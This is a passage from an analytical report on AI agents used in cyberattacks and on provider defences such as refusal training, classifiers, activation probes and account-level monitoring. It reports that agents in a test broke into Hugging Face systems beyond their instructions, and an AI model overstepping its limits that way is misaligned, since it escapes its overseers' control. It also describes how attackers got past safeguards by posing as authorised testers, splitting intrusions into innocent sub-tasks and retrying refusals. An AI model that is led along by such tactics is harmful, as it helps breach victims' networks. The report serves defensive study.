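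Some of the other cases may overlap. Trend Micro identified two groups that used agents against governments and financial organisations in Latin America, and thought they were probably separate. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also tracks two clusters of attacks in the region that rely on AI. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* covers a case that the startup Gambit uncovered. With CyberCartel, that makes six reported campaigns in the region, but there could be as few as two, because each company uses its own names for the groups it follows and readers can't match them up.

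### What other providers have published

Among providers, Google has published the findings that look most like Anthropic's. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) covers the misuse of Google's own Gemini models and of other companies' tools. According to its subtitle, attackers' use of agents has crossed "a significant threshold". The group said that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

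Whether it was the first depends on what "fully automated" means. A month earlier, The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* had described CyberCartel in nearly the same words. In September, Anthropic had described agents that attacked several victims for hours or days with minimal supervision, although people still chose the victims. The order matters less than the change since February 2026, when the *International AI Safety Report* found no known case of an AI system carrying out a real attack from end to end. By November, people were disputing which attack was the first.

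OpenAI's publications are harder to compare. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, covers two sets of accounts that spread political messages, and no break-ins. The posts on OpenAI's *Security* page from late August and September cover other matters, including a campaign to copy its models and an incident at the AI company Hugging Face. Gambit revealed that the hacker in the Mexican case used ChatGPT as well as Claude, so OpenAI's publications don't show that attackers avoid its models.

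According to Anthropic, Microsoft's threat researchers published a report in July 2026 on a method that GTG-20006 was using to steal data from hotel guests. Microsoft called the activity CaptiveCrunch, so anyone who tallied published campaigns without noticing the connection would count this one twice. But the two companies found the same method using different sources of information, which is better corroboration than outsiders had for GTG-1002.

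### Why the cases don't add up to a total

A provider's records cover only its own platform. CyberCartel spread its work over three companies' models, so no single company could have seen the whole operation. Smith reports that Anthropic blocked the group's access after Straiker shared its findings, which suggests that an outsider understood the campaign before the provider did. The operator in Taiwan ran the actual attacks on local models, which no provider could monitor. Attackers who run everything on local models will never appear in a provider's statistics.

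Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic writes that its September cases "aren't typical misuse", but the most notable and novel it found. These cases show what is possible and who is trying it, but not what an average attacker does or how often attacks succeed.

Security companies are likely to find the clumsier campaigns. Straiker got its snapshot because CyberCartel was careless, SOCRadar found a server that the attacker had left exposed, and Acronis examined the Taiwanese operator's entire system. If careful attackers also make fewer mistakes during the intrusion itself, the published cases make the agents look less effective than they are.

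Biologists face a similar difficulty when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks. If the two catches contain n₁ and n₂ fish, and m fish in the second are marked, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

The same method could give a rough number of campaigns. If a provider knew of 20 and security companies knew of 15, with five on both lists, the estimate would be 60. But it is hard to tell which campaigns are on both lists while every company uses its own names for them. The estimate would probably also be too low, because companies tip each other off, which puts more campaigns on both lists than chance would. And it would leave out campaigns that didn't use the provider's models.

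The evidence so far shows more clearly that users of this method have become more varied than that they have become more numerous. In 2025 the known users were one criminal and one group that Anthropic linked to a state. A year later they included students, a political activist, a long-established bank-robbing gang and a lone operator whose only obvious goal was to break into as many places as possible. With so many different people taking it up, the total has probably grown too, but no one knows how fast.

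### Can ordinary security manage it?

Many security professionals think the evidence does not justify the level of alarm. Johnson (2026) collected their views in September in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the recent hacks seriously but objected to using them as an excuse to predict doom. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, argued that companies can limit what their agents may do and monitor them for unusual behaviour.

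Most of this argument was about agents that had escaped the control of the AI companies testing them. Hartman's measures suit that problem well, but a criminal doesn't want to restrict an agent that is breaking into a bank. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's NCSC, made a point that applies better to criminals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that a swarm of agents might soon be able to take over the entire internet. Martin found this not credible because Amodei hadn't explained how the swarm would survive or escape law enforcement. Human attackers need servers, accounts and a way to get paid, and the police can go after all of these however capable the model is.

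Anthropic's cases also support the sceptics. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, unpatched software and phishing emails, and Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique. Google's researchers add that the automated tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave obvious traces even when they succeed, as Otto reported. An organisation that patches its software promptly, protects its passwords and monitors its alerts should therefore stop or notice many of these attacks.

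The speed of attacks is the main difficulty. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Even obvious traces of an intrusion help little if nobody reads them until the next morning. Large companies have staff who watch for intrusions at night, but most small ones don't, and cheaper attacks let attackers target more small organisations.

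Some defences also become ineffective sooner than they used to. Security products often rely on recognising known malicious software, which used to force attackers to spend time building new tools. GTG-20006's agents checked whether such products had detected its software and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. GTG-10007's agents found more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment in one month, and no fix is available for a flaw the manufacturer doesn't know about. Defences that don't depend on recognising a particular tool or flaw, such as limiting how much of a network each account can reach, remain more effective.

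Advice to individual organisations is less effective against the thefts through suppliers. The roughly 200 businesses that lost data to the ShinyHunters affiliate could have followed every recommendation on their own networks and still lost it, because the intruder never had to enter those networks.

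## Why does refusal training not stop it?

Providers train their models to refuse requests for help with crime, but attackers have still got a great deal of help from them. Anthropic describes Claude as "extensively trained to avoid harmful behaviors", yet GTG-1002 used it against about 30 organisations. The training teaches a model to respond to the text it receives, and that text often doesn't show whether the work is a lawful security test or a break-in.

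### How a model learns to refuse

A language model produces text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing among the more likely ones. After the first round of training, on very large amounts of text, it continues a criminal's request much as it would any other. Refusal training changes the token probabilities. The developer collects example conversations, including some in which the reply politely declines a harmful request, and adjusts the model's weights until a refusal becomes the likely continuation of similar requests.

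The next stage of training uses feedback. The model writes several replies to the same request, and the best is chosen by human graders or by another model following written guidelines. Further training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. Graders mark down a reply that helps a thief, but they also mark down one that refuses to explain how a door lock works, because a model that refuses too much is of little use.

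Refusal training gives a model a tendency to refuse, which can be written as P(refuse | x), the probability of refusal given the text x. For an agent, x includes its standing instructions, the user's messages and whatever its tools have returned, so the agent may refuse at any step of a long job. But two users who produce the same x face the same probability of refusal, whatever they plan to do with the answer. Research on why safety training fails has also found that models don't reliably extend what they learned to situations the training examples didn't cover.

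### Permission is a fact about the world

Suppose two people each ask a model to look for weaknesses in a hospital's network, and both write that the hospital has hired them. One has a signed contract and the other is lying. Even a perfect reader couldn't tell from those words alone which one is lying.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Before reading the request, a model (or anyone else) might put the odds that a given user is an attacker at some figure. Reading x should change the odds like this:

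odds of attacker after reading x = odds before × P(x | attacker) / P(x | tester)

The last fraction compares how likely an attacker and a genuine tester are to write x. If attackers write carelessly, the fraction can be large, and x helps to tell the two apart. If an attacker writes just what a tester would, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. More training can help a model use the clues in x, but it can't help when x contains none.

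ThreatLocker, a company that sells security software, makes the same argument without the mathematics. It writes that authorisation and intent separate a test from a crime, "not necessarily the code". It applies this to a breach in which the alleged attackers used Cursor, an AI coding tool. According to ThreatLocker, they didn't have to remove all of the tool's safety features, only persuade it that their intentions were good. ThreatLocker concludes that companies shouldn't treat a model's guardrails as a security boundary. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion follows from the argument.

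A model can ask for proof that a penetration test is authorized, but if the user pastes in a contract, the model can't phone the organization that supposedly signed it to check. Some companies publicly invite people to test certain systems and publish rules for doing so, which an agent with web access could look up and follow. But most penetration tests take place under private contracts, so somebody has to check the user's identity and purpose outside the conversation.

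GTG-1002's operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting the model to take part. The lie was plausible because employees of real security firms ask for the same work every day, and a model that never accepted the claim would be useless to them.

The false claim also changes what counts as good behaviour for the model. Once it treats the work as a lawful test, finding a way in is a success to report, and a password that opens another system is a useful finding for the client. Training that makes a model thorough and persistent when it helps an honest tester therefore has the same effect when it helps an impostor. The impostor doesn't need to persuade the model again at each step unless something in the work contradicts the story.

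### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

The group also hid most of the operation from the agents doing the work. Anthropic found that the scaffold gave sub-agents small technical jobs that each looked legitimate in isolation, and that Claude carried them out without the wider malicious context. Checking whether a password works and listing the services on a network are ordinary requests from a system administrator, so a sub-agent that receives only one such job has little reason to decline it.

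This is a different weakness from the one about permission, and a small calculation shows how it arises. Assume that one in 100 users who ask for some kind of security work is an attacker, and that each task in an intrusion is one and a half times as likely to come from an attacker as from a tester. After seeing one such task, the probability that the user is an attacker rises only from 1% to about 1.5%. If k tasks count as independent pieces of evidence, the odds are

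(1 / 99) × 1.5ᵏ

The probability that the work is part of an intrusion is about 37% after ten tasks and about 97% after 20. Someone who saw all 20 would have good reason to stop the work, even though no single task justified a refusal. If the tasks are split among 20 sub-agents, the probability based on any one sub-agent's task is never more than 1.5%.

The numbers are invented, and real tasks aren't independent. A tester who maps a network will very probably go on to look for weaknesses in it, so the second task is weaker evidence than the calculation assumes. In the worst case, a lawful test and a break-in follow the same sequence of steps, and seeing all of them helps no more than seeing one. Showing a model the full sequence therefore helps only if attackers do things that testers don't.

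GTG-1002 had Claude sort stolen data by its intelligence value. A tester has to show the client that an intruder could have reached the data, but hardly ever needs to know which records a spy would find most useful. The operation also targeted many unrelated organisations at once, which a large security firm might do but which at least warrants a question. Claude kept the work on each target separate, so an instance working on one company would not have seen the work on the others. Anthropic reports that the role-play hid the attack for long enough to get the campaign started, but that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Reviewing an account's activity over time can therefore reveal misuse that is not apparent from any single request.

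The lead agent's cooperation is harder to explain, because an agent that splits up an attack must know more about it than the agents that receive the pieces. The two deceptions probably worked together. The lead could see much of the plan but had been told it was a lawful test, while the sub-agents saw too little for its lawfulness to come into question. But the scaffold also did some of the orchestrating, so perhaps no instance of Claude ever saw the whole plan. Anthropic doesn't describe how much each instance could see. This matters for the remedy, because better judgement by the model might have stopped the campaign if the lead knew nearly everything, but couldn't have if only the scaffold held that information.

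### Simple scaffolds were enough

A year later, attackers needed less preparation. The security company CrowdStrike published a study of four groups on 21 October 2026. Geller (2026) reports in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* that these groups used AI agents to make decisions and carry out commands, as well as using AI to write tools. Two of the groups had sophisticated scaffolds. The other two had simple ones but still broke into "numerous organizations".

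CrowdStrike concluded that the main barrier to scaling up such a campaign is the token budget rather than the difficulty of the engineering. GTG-1002's operators, by contrast, had to put a lot of human labour into their scaffold before they could start. CrowdStrike's conclusion also suggests that refusals weren't what held these groups back, but this is only an inference, because CrowdStrike was comparing engineering with tokens. It also studied groups whose agents were already making decisions and running commands, so its findings can't show how many others gave up after a model refused.

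A token budget is also a weaker barrier than it sounds. The activist behind GTG-50029 used access keys stolen from paying customers, so other people paid for the tokens. Geller notes that CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months. CrowdStrike sells protection against these hackers, but its forecast fits the rest of the evidence. If attackers no longer need an elaborate scaffold, they need less skill to run a working campaign, and the model's refusals matter more.

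Attackers don't seem to need the most capable models, either. In the cases Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, they used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos classes, and it was illicit distillation, which means using a model's outputs to train another model.

Attackers' use of weaker models is poor evidence that they prefer models that are easier to fool. Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to general use only on 9 June 2026, so ordinary customers couldn't have used a Fable model for most of those nine months. Stronger safeguards and higher prices may also have contributed to this pattern, and Anthropic can only publish the cases it has detected. At least one criminal, GTG-50020, wanted a model that Anthropic hadn't released. It is safer to conclude that the older classes were good enough for many serious intrusions,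 so better refusals in the newest model don't help much while a provider still offers the earlier ones with weaker safeguards.

### Refusing the defenders

Training models to refuse more would hamper defenders, and not only when they run penetration tests. Someone responding to a break-in has to read the intruder's code and work out which weakness let the intruder in and which passwords they took. Anthropic says its threat intelligence team used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the GTG-1002 investigation. A model trained to avoid anything that looked like an attack would have been of little help, because that data was full of records of one.

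Because attackers are a small minority, even a fairly accurate rule refuses many more honest people than criminals. Suppose 10,000 users claim to be authorised testers, 100 of them are lying, and the provider can choose between two levels of strictness.

| | Attackers refused (of 100) | Honest testers refused (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate rule | 50 | 495 (5%) |
| Strict rule | 90 | 3,960 (40%) |

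The strict rule stops 40 more attackers and turns away 3,465 more honest testers, or about 87 for each extra attacker. This ratio depends on how well the text distinguishes attackers from testers. If both groups write the same way, a rule that refuses 90% of the attackers must also refuse 90% of the testers.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the user is an attacker, H the harm done by helping one, and B the benefit of helping an honest user. Refusing is better on average when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, or in other words when

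p > B / (B + H)

If helping an attacker does 50 times as much harm as helping a tester does good, the model should refuse once more than about 2% of the people asking are attackers. At one attacker in 100, it should still help. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and the model should refuse nearly everyone. A blanket refusal therefore makes sense for a request for instructions to make a nerve agent, because very few people have a good reason to ask and the agent could kill thousands. It makes much less sense for a request to check a server for known flaws. Some cybersecurity requests are closer to the nerve agent case. For example, few honest people need a finished program that locks a stranger's files and demands a ransom, so refusing to write one does little harm.

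Running intrusions in parallel raises the potential harm, H, because one deceived model can now help with 30 break-ins instead of one. That is a fair argument for more caution than providers needed when models only gave advice. But defenders use agents too, and this raises the potential benefit, B, because an agent that finds and reports flaws in 30 hospitals' systems does more good than one that answers a single engineer's question.

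Long jobs make wrongful refusals more costly than their rate suggests. Suppose a model wrongly refuses only 1% of the steps in a lawful test, that each step carries the same independent risk, and that a refusal halts the job until somebody intervenes. A test with 200 steps then runs to the end without an interruption with probability

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

A person would need to step in on about seven in eight tests, so a team that wants to check its systems overnight would lose much of the benefit of having an agent. During a real intrusion, the delay could be harmful, because an attacker can move quickly. One ShinyHunters affiliate took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

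Refusals probably burden defenders more than attackers. An attacker who meets a refusal can invent a better story or switch to another model without an employer's approval. A hospital's security staff may be allowed to use only one provider's model, and they can't send patient records to another just because the first one declined. Honest users do have the advantage that they can prove who they are if the provider gives them a way to do it, but this is an argument for checking identity rather than for training the model to refuse more.

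### What refusal still achieves

Refusal training does stop some people, especially those who ask plainly for help with a crime. Many who might try that lack the patience and knowledge to pose convincingly as a penetration tester. Nobody can count the break-ins that didn't happen because someone gave up, and published cases are a poor guide because they mostly describe attackers who got past the refusals or avoided them.

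The clearest evidence that refusal training has an effect comes from the operator in Taiwan. Commercial models helped the operator build the attack system but refused to help with the break-ins. The trade-off above would lead one to expect roughly this result, since a system for coordinating agents has many lawful uses and breaking into a stranger's network has none. The refusals didn't prevent the campaign, but they pushed the operator onto less capable local models. This is a single case, and there's no way to know how much more damage the operator would have done with the commercial models.

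Refusals make attacks harder even for attackers who stay with a hosted model. GTG-1002 had to invent a cover story and keep it consistent. It also had to hide the purpose of the work from its sub-agents, which probably made them less useful, since sub-agents work better from clear briefs that explain the goal.

A further benefit is that failed attempts leave traces. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of request with probability r each time, independently of earlier attempts. The average number of attempts before it complies is

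1 / (1 − r)

That is ten attempts when r is 90% and 100 when r is 99%. A scaffold can easily make 100 attempts, so refusals alone won't stop a determined attacker. But the provider of a hosted model will then have a record of 99 refusals to somebody who keeps asking for the same thing. If the attacker spreads the attempts over several accounts, each account looks less suspicious, though opening the accounts takes some effort. Refusals are more useful to a provider that reviews these records than to one that treats each conversation as finished once the model declines.

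None of this applies to an open-weight model whose refusals somebody has removed. Alger (2026) reports that researchers at ThreatDown, a security company, found 6,644 models with labels such as "uncensored" on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. These models had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. They are easy to get, but the figures do not measure how many criminals use them. One person or program can download the same model many times, and many people want one for fiction, for research or because they dislike refusals. Some are presumably security testers whom a hosted model had wrongly refused.

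## How can a provider detect a campaign among ordinary requests?

Besides the model's own refusals, the provider of a hosted model can check requests and answers with separate software, look for signs of misuse inside the model, block work in progress, review what an account does over time, compare accounts with one another, and have people investigate. Measures later in this list generally have more evidence but act later. They all face the difficulty that almost everyone who uses the model is honest.

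### Why most alarms are false

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a provider handles 10 million sessions and that 1,000 of them are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. The number of alarms is

0.95 × 1,000 + 0.001 × 9,999,000 ≈ 10,950

Only 950 of these alarms are right, which is under 9%. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take one person about 1,825 hours, or roughly a working year.

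Catching more of the attackers would barely help. A detector that caught all 1,000 would still raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help far more, since nearly half the alarms would then be correct.

A second check can have a similar effect. If it keeps 90% of the correct alarms and only 5% of the false ones, 855 correct and 500 false alarms remain, so about 63% of the remaining alarms are correct. But this works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both flag penetration tests as break-ins, the second will keep many of the first's false alarms.

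### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a separate automated system that labels requests or outputs as allowed or not. It is often a language model that applies a written policy. The provider can run it on a request before the main model answers, and on the answer before the user receives it or the scaffold carries out any command in it.

The main drawback is cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that checking every interaction with a model about as capable as the one being monitored could double the expense. A cheaper classifier may misjudge difficult cases, which are common in security work.

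What the classifier has to judge also matters. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor setups on about 6,200 conversations between users and agents. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When users had split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces, monitors did well whether they judged the content of the conversation or the agent's actions.

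When a harmful instruction reached the agent through something it read, such as an email, a monitor that judged the content scored 0.52. The monitor scored 0.985 when it was given the same text but told to judge the agent's latest action. Attackers can lie about who they are and what the work is for, but the agent still has to act to get anything done. An action doesn't show whether it was permitted, though, and a classifier that examines one conversation can't account for work in another.

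### Probes inside the model

While a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. These hold much of the information the model has extracted from the text so far. A probe is a small detector that checks activations for signs of misuse. The model computes the activations anyway, so the provider only has to run the probe. Anthropic found that simple probes added almost no computation and performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

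The simplest kind of probe multiplies the activations of each token, xⱼ, by a set of learned weights, w, and averages the results over all n tokens:

score = (1 / n) Σ w · xⱼ

Averaging a probe's scores over a long session can hide a short harmful passage. If 100 of 10,000 tokens are harmful, they supply only 1% of the scores in the average. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed probes that use the highest scores instead, so that a short harmful passage still stands out. Their best probes performed about as well as a language-model classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

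They also tested a probe for deciding which requests needed a closer look. The system relied on the probe's score when it was very high or very low, and sent the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the uncertainty was large. A harmful request that the probe confidently scores as harmless still never reaches the language model, which is the stronger check.

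Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a probe built for agents. They work at Reflection AI, which develops the model the probe monitors. The probe updates a running summary during the session, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token. They trained it on about a million labelled passages, many from simulated attacks, so that it would learn where in a session the harm occurs. The table compares the probe with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, which they used as a text classifier with a written policy. They first set both to flag at most 5% of a separate set of harmless sessions.

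| What the test measured | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught in agent sessions | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful single requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Harmless single requests about security wrongly flagged | 5.73% | 2.93% |
| Harmless coding sessions wrongly flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe's clear advantage is in long agent sessions, where an intrusion would take place. Some of that advantage probably comes from training on the same kind of data as the test, whereas Kimi K3 had only instructions. The probe also raised more false alarms. At its rate of 0.56%, the 10 million sessions in the earlier example would produce about 56,000. A stricter setting cut the rate on coding sessions to 0.09%, but it also reduced the share of harmful single requests the probe caught to 67.6%.

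Alfano and colleagues also tested the probe on recorded attacks that had got past the main model's refusals. The share of attempts that succeeded without raising an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. For 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour they tested, at least one successful attempt still went unnoticed. The attackers had never faced the probe, so they could not adapt to it. Kramár and colleagues found that their own probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who did adapt.

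### Blocking in real time

An alarm can prevent harm only if the provider acts on it before the damage is done. For an agent, the best time to intervene is usually just before it carries out a command, because nobody can recall data once it has left the victim's network. Classifiers and probes can both work this quickly, but holding back the model's output until they finish may slow the service for everyone.

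The delay can be small. Alfano and colleagues released each piece of text only after the probe had scored it. With 64 people using the system at once, sharing a processor between the probe and the model cut the system's output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss to 0.6% but added the cost of the extra hardware.

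Choosing the right moment to block a harmful conversation is harder than detecting one. Pramod and colleagues marked a window in each harmful conversation, from when the agent first committed to something harmful until the action that achieved the user's goal. They checked whether a monitor's first alarm fell inside it. Most monitors eventually flagged 78 to 96% of the harmful jobs that users had split into pieces, but monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first alarm inside the window in only 33 to 50% of cases.

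They also tested a method published by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues in 2025. Each time a new request arrives, the monitor rereads the whole series. Two versions had an AUC of about 0.95 for these jobs, but they raised their first alarm at the right time in only 14% and 26% of cases. A monitor can therefore be very good at recognising that a whole conversation is harmful and still be a poor guide to when to interrupt it.

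Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparation that did no harm in itself. An early alarm has some benefit if the user is an attacker, but an honest tester has to prepare in much the same way, so blocking at that point stops both.

Many monitors also raised an alarm when the agent had already refused. On most of the models that Pramod and colleagues tried, monitors that judged actions flagged 28 to 48% of the conversations in which the agent declined the harmful request as soon as it came up. The researchers count these flags as false alarms, which is fair if the provider is deciding whether to interrupt the work. But a refused request is still evidence about the user, so a provider may want to record it without blocking anything.

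These tests were easier than real use in some ways. A single open-weight model wrote the agents' side of the conversations and simulated their tools. The tests also allowed the monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, which would cause about a million interruptions in the example of 10 million sessions.

### Monitoring an account over time

Account-level monitoring means judging a user's activity over time instead of one request at a time. Weak evidence can then add up. As another illustration, suppose that there is one attacker for every 9,999 honest users, and that each request from an account is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. After k independent requests, the probability that the account belongs to an attacker is

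2ᵏ / (2ᵏ + 9,999)

This is about 9% after ten requests and 77% after fifteen.

Real requests aren't independent, because one often leads to the next, as with the tasks in a penetration test. If the fifteen requests are really five groups of three, and each group counts as only one piece of evidence, the probability is 2⁵ / (2⁵ + 9,999), or about 0.3%. A provider that treated all fifteen requests as independent would calculate 77%.

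A person's job also connects their requests. A penetration tester's requests look like an attack today and will again tomorrow. Suppose there are ten honest testers for every attacker and their requests look exactly alike. A long record will rule out accountants and novelists but not testers, so the probability that an account belongs to an attacker never rises above one in eleven, or about 9%. To tell attackers from testers, the provider needs a different kind of evidence, such as victims who have no connection with one another, or a verified identity.

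A provider must also choose which requests to keep, because the model that judges them has a limited context. If it keeps only the latest requests, a long run of harmless ones will push the suspicious ones out. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests. Whenever a new request arrived, a language model read the saved ones together and judged whether the user was harmful.

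Tests of combining evidence across a user's requests used simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests and questions about biology and cybersecurity. With the larger of two language models as judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the smaller model it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so keeping the evidence seems to help much more when the judge can interpret it. False alarms still increased sharply when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's history. The method also requires the provider to link all of a person's requests, which is difficult if that person has several accounts.

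### Finding links between accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for campaigns spread over several accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. Other software then turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar work. The new monitor uses the embedding to group the conversation with similar ones from other accounts. When a group has collected enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations side by side and decides whether they belong to one campaign.

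Grouping past conversations makes detection fast enough for live traffic. If 10 million conversations fell into 5,000 groups, the software would compare each new request with 5,000 groups instead of 10 million conversations. The language model reads only the rare suspicious groups, so about 99% of the traffic in the test had almost no extra delay.

Brown and colleagues hid simulated attacks among 100 times as many harmless conversations. The new monitor caught 65.8% of the campaigns while wrongly blocking 1.47% of the harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. At a looser setting, the new monitor caught 85% and wrongly blocked 4.3%, while the ordinary one wrongly blocked about 9% to catch as many. The new monitor also caught campaigns sooner, which matters at least as much, because an alarm raised after the last theft is too late to prevent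 any of them.

Six people with full knowledge of the monitor then spent two months trying to defeat it, and Brown and colleagues used the results to improve it. The monitor was also useful against ordinary attempts to get past a model's refusals, since people tend to reuse variations of the same attempt in different sessions. But someone who works very hard to disguise the tasks can still complete part of an attack.

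The improvement is real, but the test was easier than detection on a public service would be. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage shrinks as the amount of harmless traffic grows very large, and the example above has almost 10,000 honest sessions for each malicious one, not 100. A false-alarm rate of 1.47% would also interrupt about 147,000 of those honest sessions. Some would probably come from people doing similar work, since 30 students doing the same security exercise could look very much like one person with 30 accounts.

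### Human investigation

Investigators can use evidence that never passes through the model. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's leads come from its detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Its investigators work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They then ban the accounts and use their findings to improve the automated systems.

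Outside leads can fill gaps in a provider's own records. In the CyberCartel case, the company that found the group's working files could see how the group combined models from three providers. But human investigators are slow and expensive, so they can review only a small part of what the automated layers flag. They will also miss a campaign if neither those layers nor anyone outside has given them a reason to look.

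Anthropic detected GTG-1002 only after the campaign had begun, because an alarm that depends on sustained activity can't sound until there has been some.

Investigators also have to decide when to act. Banning an account at once limits the harm but alerts the attackers, who may move to accounts that the provider hasn't found. Waiting may reveal more accounts and victims, but it lets the intrusions continue. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it found them, which seems right when the attackers are already inside other people's networks.

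### What the companies run now

After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It also started work on better ways to investigate large operations spread over many accounts. By June 2026, Guru and colleagues reported that the company had extended its classifiers and probes to cover techniques common among the riskiest of the 832 banned accounts. It was also blocking some requests to its most capable models in real time, including those to develop ransomware or copy data out in bulk.

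Seven months after publishing the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic was still developing ways to detect the behaviour that had set it apart, such as long autonomous runs in which the model itself decides when to change course. The company had already added blocks for recognisable harmful requests. The delay in detecting orchestration is understandable, because honest customers also pay for agents that work alone for hours.

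OpenAI has added safeguards with successive models. For GPT-5.5, it listed conversation monitoring and enforcement against individual users as separate safeguards. With GPT-5.6, it introduced probes that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. It also scans some conversations in real time and looks for unsafe patterns across conversations. OpenAI says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in that family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. That figure doesn't measure how much detection has improved, because "potentially harmful" activity includes legitimate security work.

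OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get harmful cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers would have to deal with the rest. OpenAI's monitors now use more context for accounts that the company considers higher risk. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the model was trained to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from these users. This does less harm to honest testers than a strict rule for everyone would, provided that the risk assessment is better than chance at telling them from attackers.

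OpenAI also began monitoring its models more closely because agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into systems at Hugging Face. It has since added software that checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop work that seems unauthorised. This software is meant to catch a model that exceeds its instructions. It doesn't replace monitoring for misuse, because a criminal's agent may be following its instructions.

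Google has put probes for cyber misuse into the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues, whose research informed these probes, studied only requests to the model and left its outputs for later work. They present probes as an addition to measures that deal with users, which makes sense because their methods did little against attackers who adapted.

### Privacy and wrongly blocked users

Earlier detection generally requires more surveillance. A probe can score a request without storing anything, but account-level monitoring needs a record of what people asked. Finding links between accounts means comparing different customers' work, and an employee may read that work during an investigation. Some of it is very sensitive, since a hospital that uses a model to find weaknesses in its network gives the provider a list of ways to break in.

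Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism and treat its false alarms as an ethical question. Those alarms are also unevenly distributed among users. If a 0.1% error rate applied to every session at random, someone with 200 sessions a year would have about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, most accountants will probably never have one, while a penetration tester may have one every week.

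The checks also burden people who don't work in security. OpenAI warns that they may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and some work not directly related to cybersecurity. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI let people whose requests were blocked in ChatGPT or its coding tool try again on a less capable model. That is a sensible way to limit the effect of a false alarm, but attackers can also try again, and weaker models have been good enough for many of them.

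An undetected campaign, however, would expose the data of people who never agreed to the provider's terms and can't protect themselves by choosing a different model. GTG-1002 had up to two weeks before Anthropic detected it, and other attackers have needed only hours. Some surveillance of accounts therefore seems justified, but this doesn't mean a provider should ban people on weak evidence.

In the accumulation example, if the provider bans every account that reaches a 9% probability of belonging to an attacker, it will ban about ten honest users for each attacker. Waiting until 77% reduces that to about three honest users for every ten attackers. A reasonable compromise is to take mild steps first, such as delaying a risky command or refusing more dual-use requests, and to save bans for stronger evidence.

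That evidence may arrive sooner with an agent than with a person. Someone typing by hand could take an hour to get from the tenth request to the fifteenth, but an agent that sends several requests a second would get there almost at once. Five more requests usually matter little if they only read a web page or list files, but a single request that copies a database of patient records can do serious harm. The provider therefore has most reason to hold back that kind of action while it is still unsure about the user.

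## How can providers control who gets the strongest hacking abilities?

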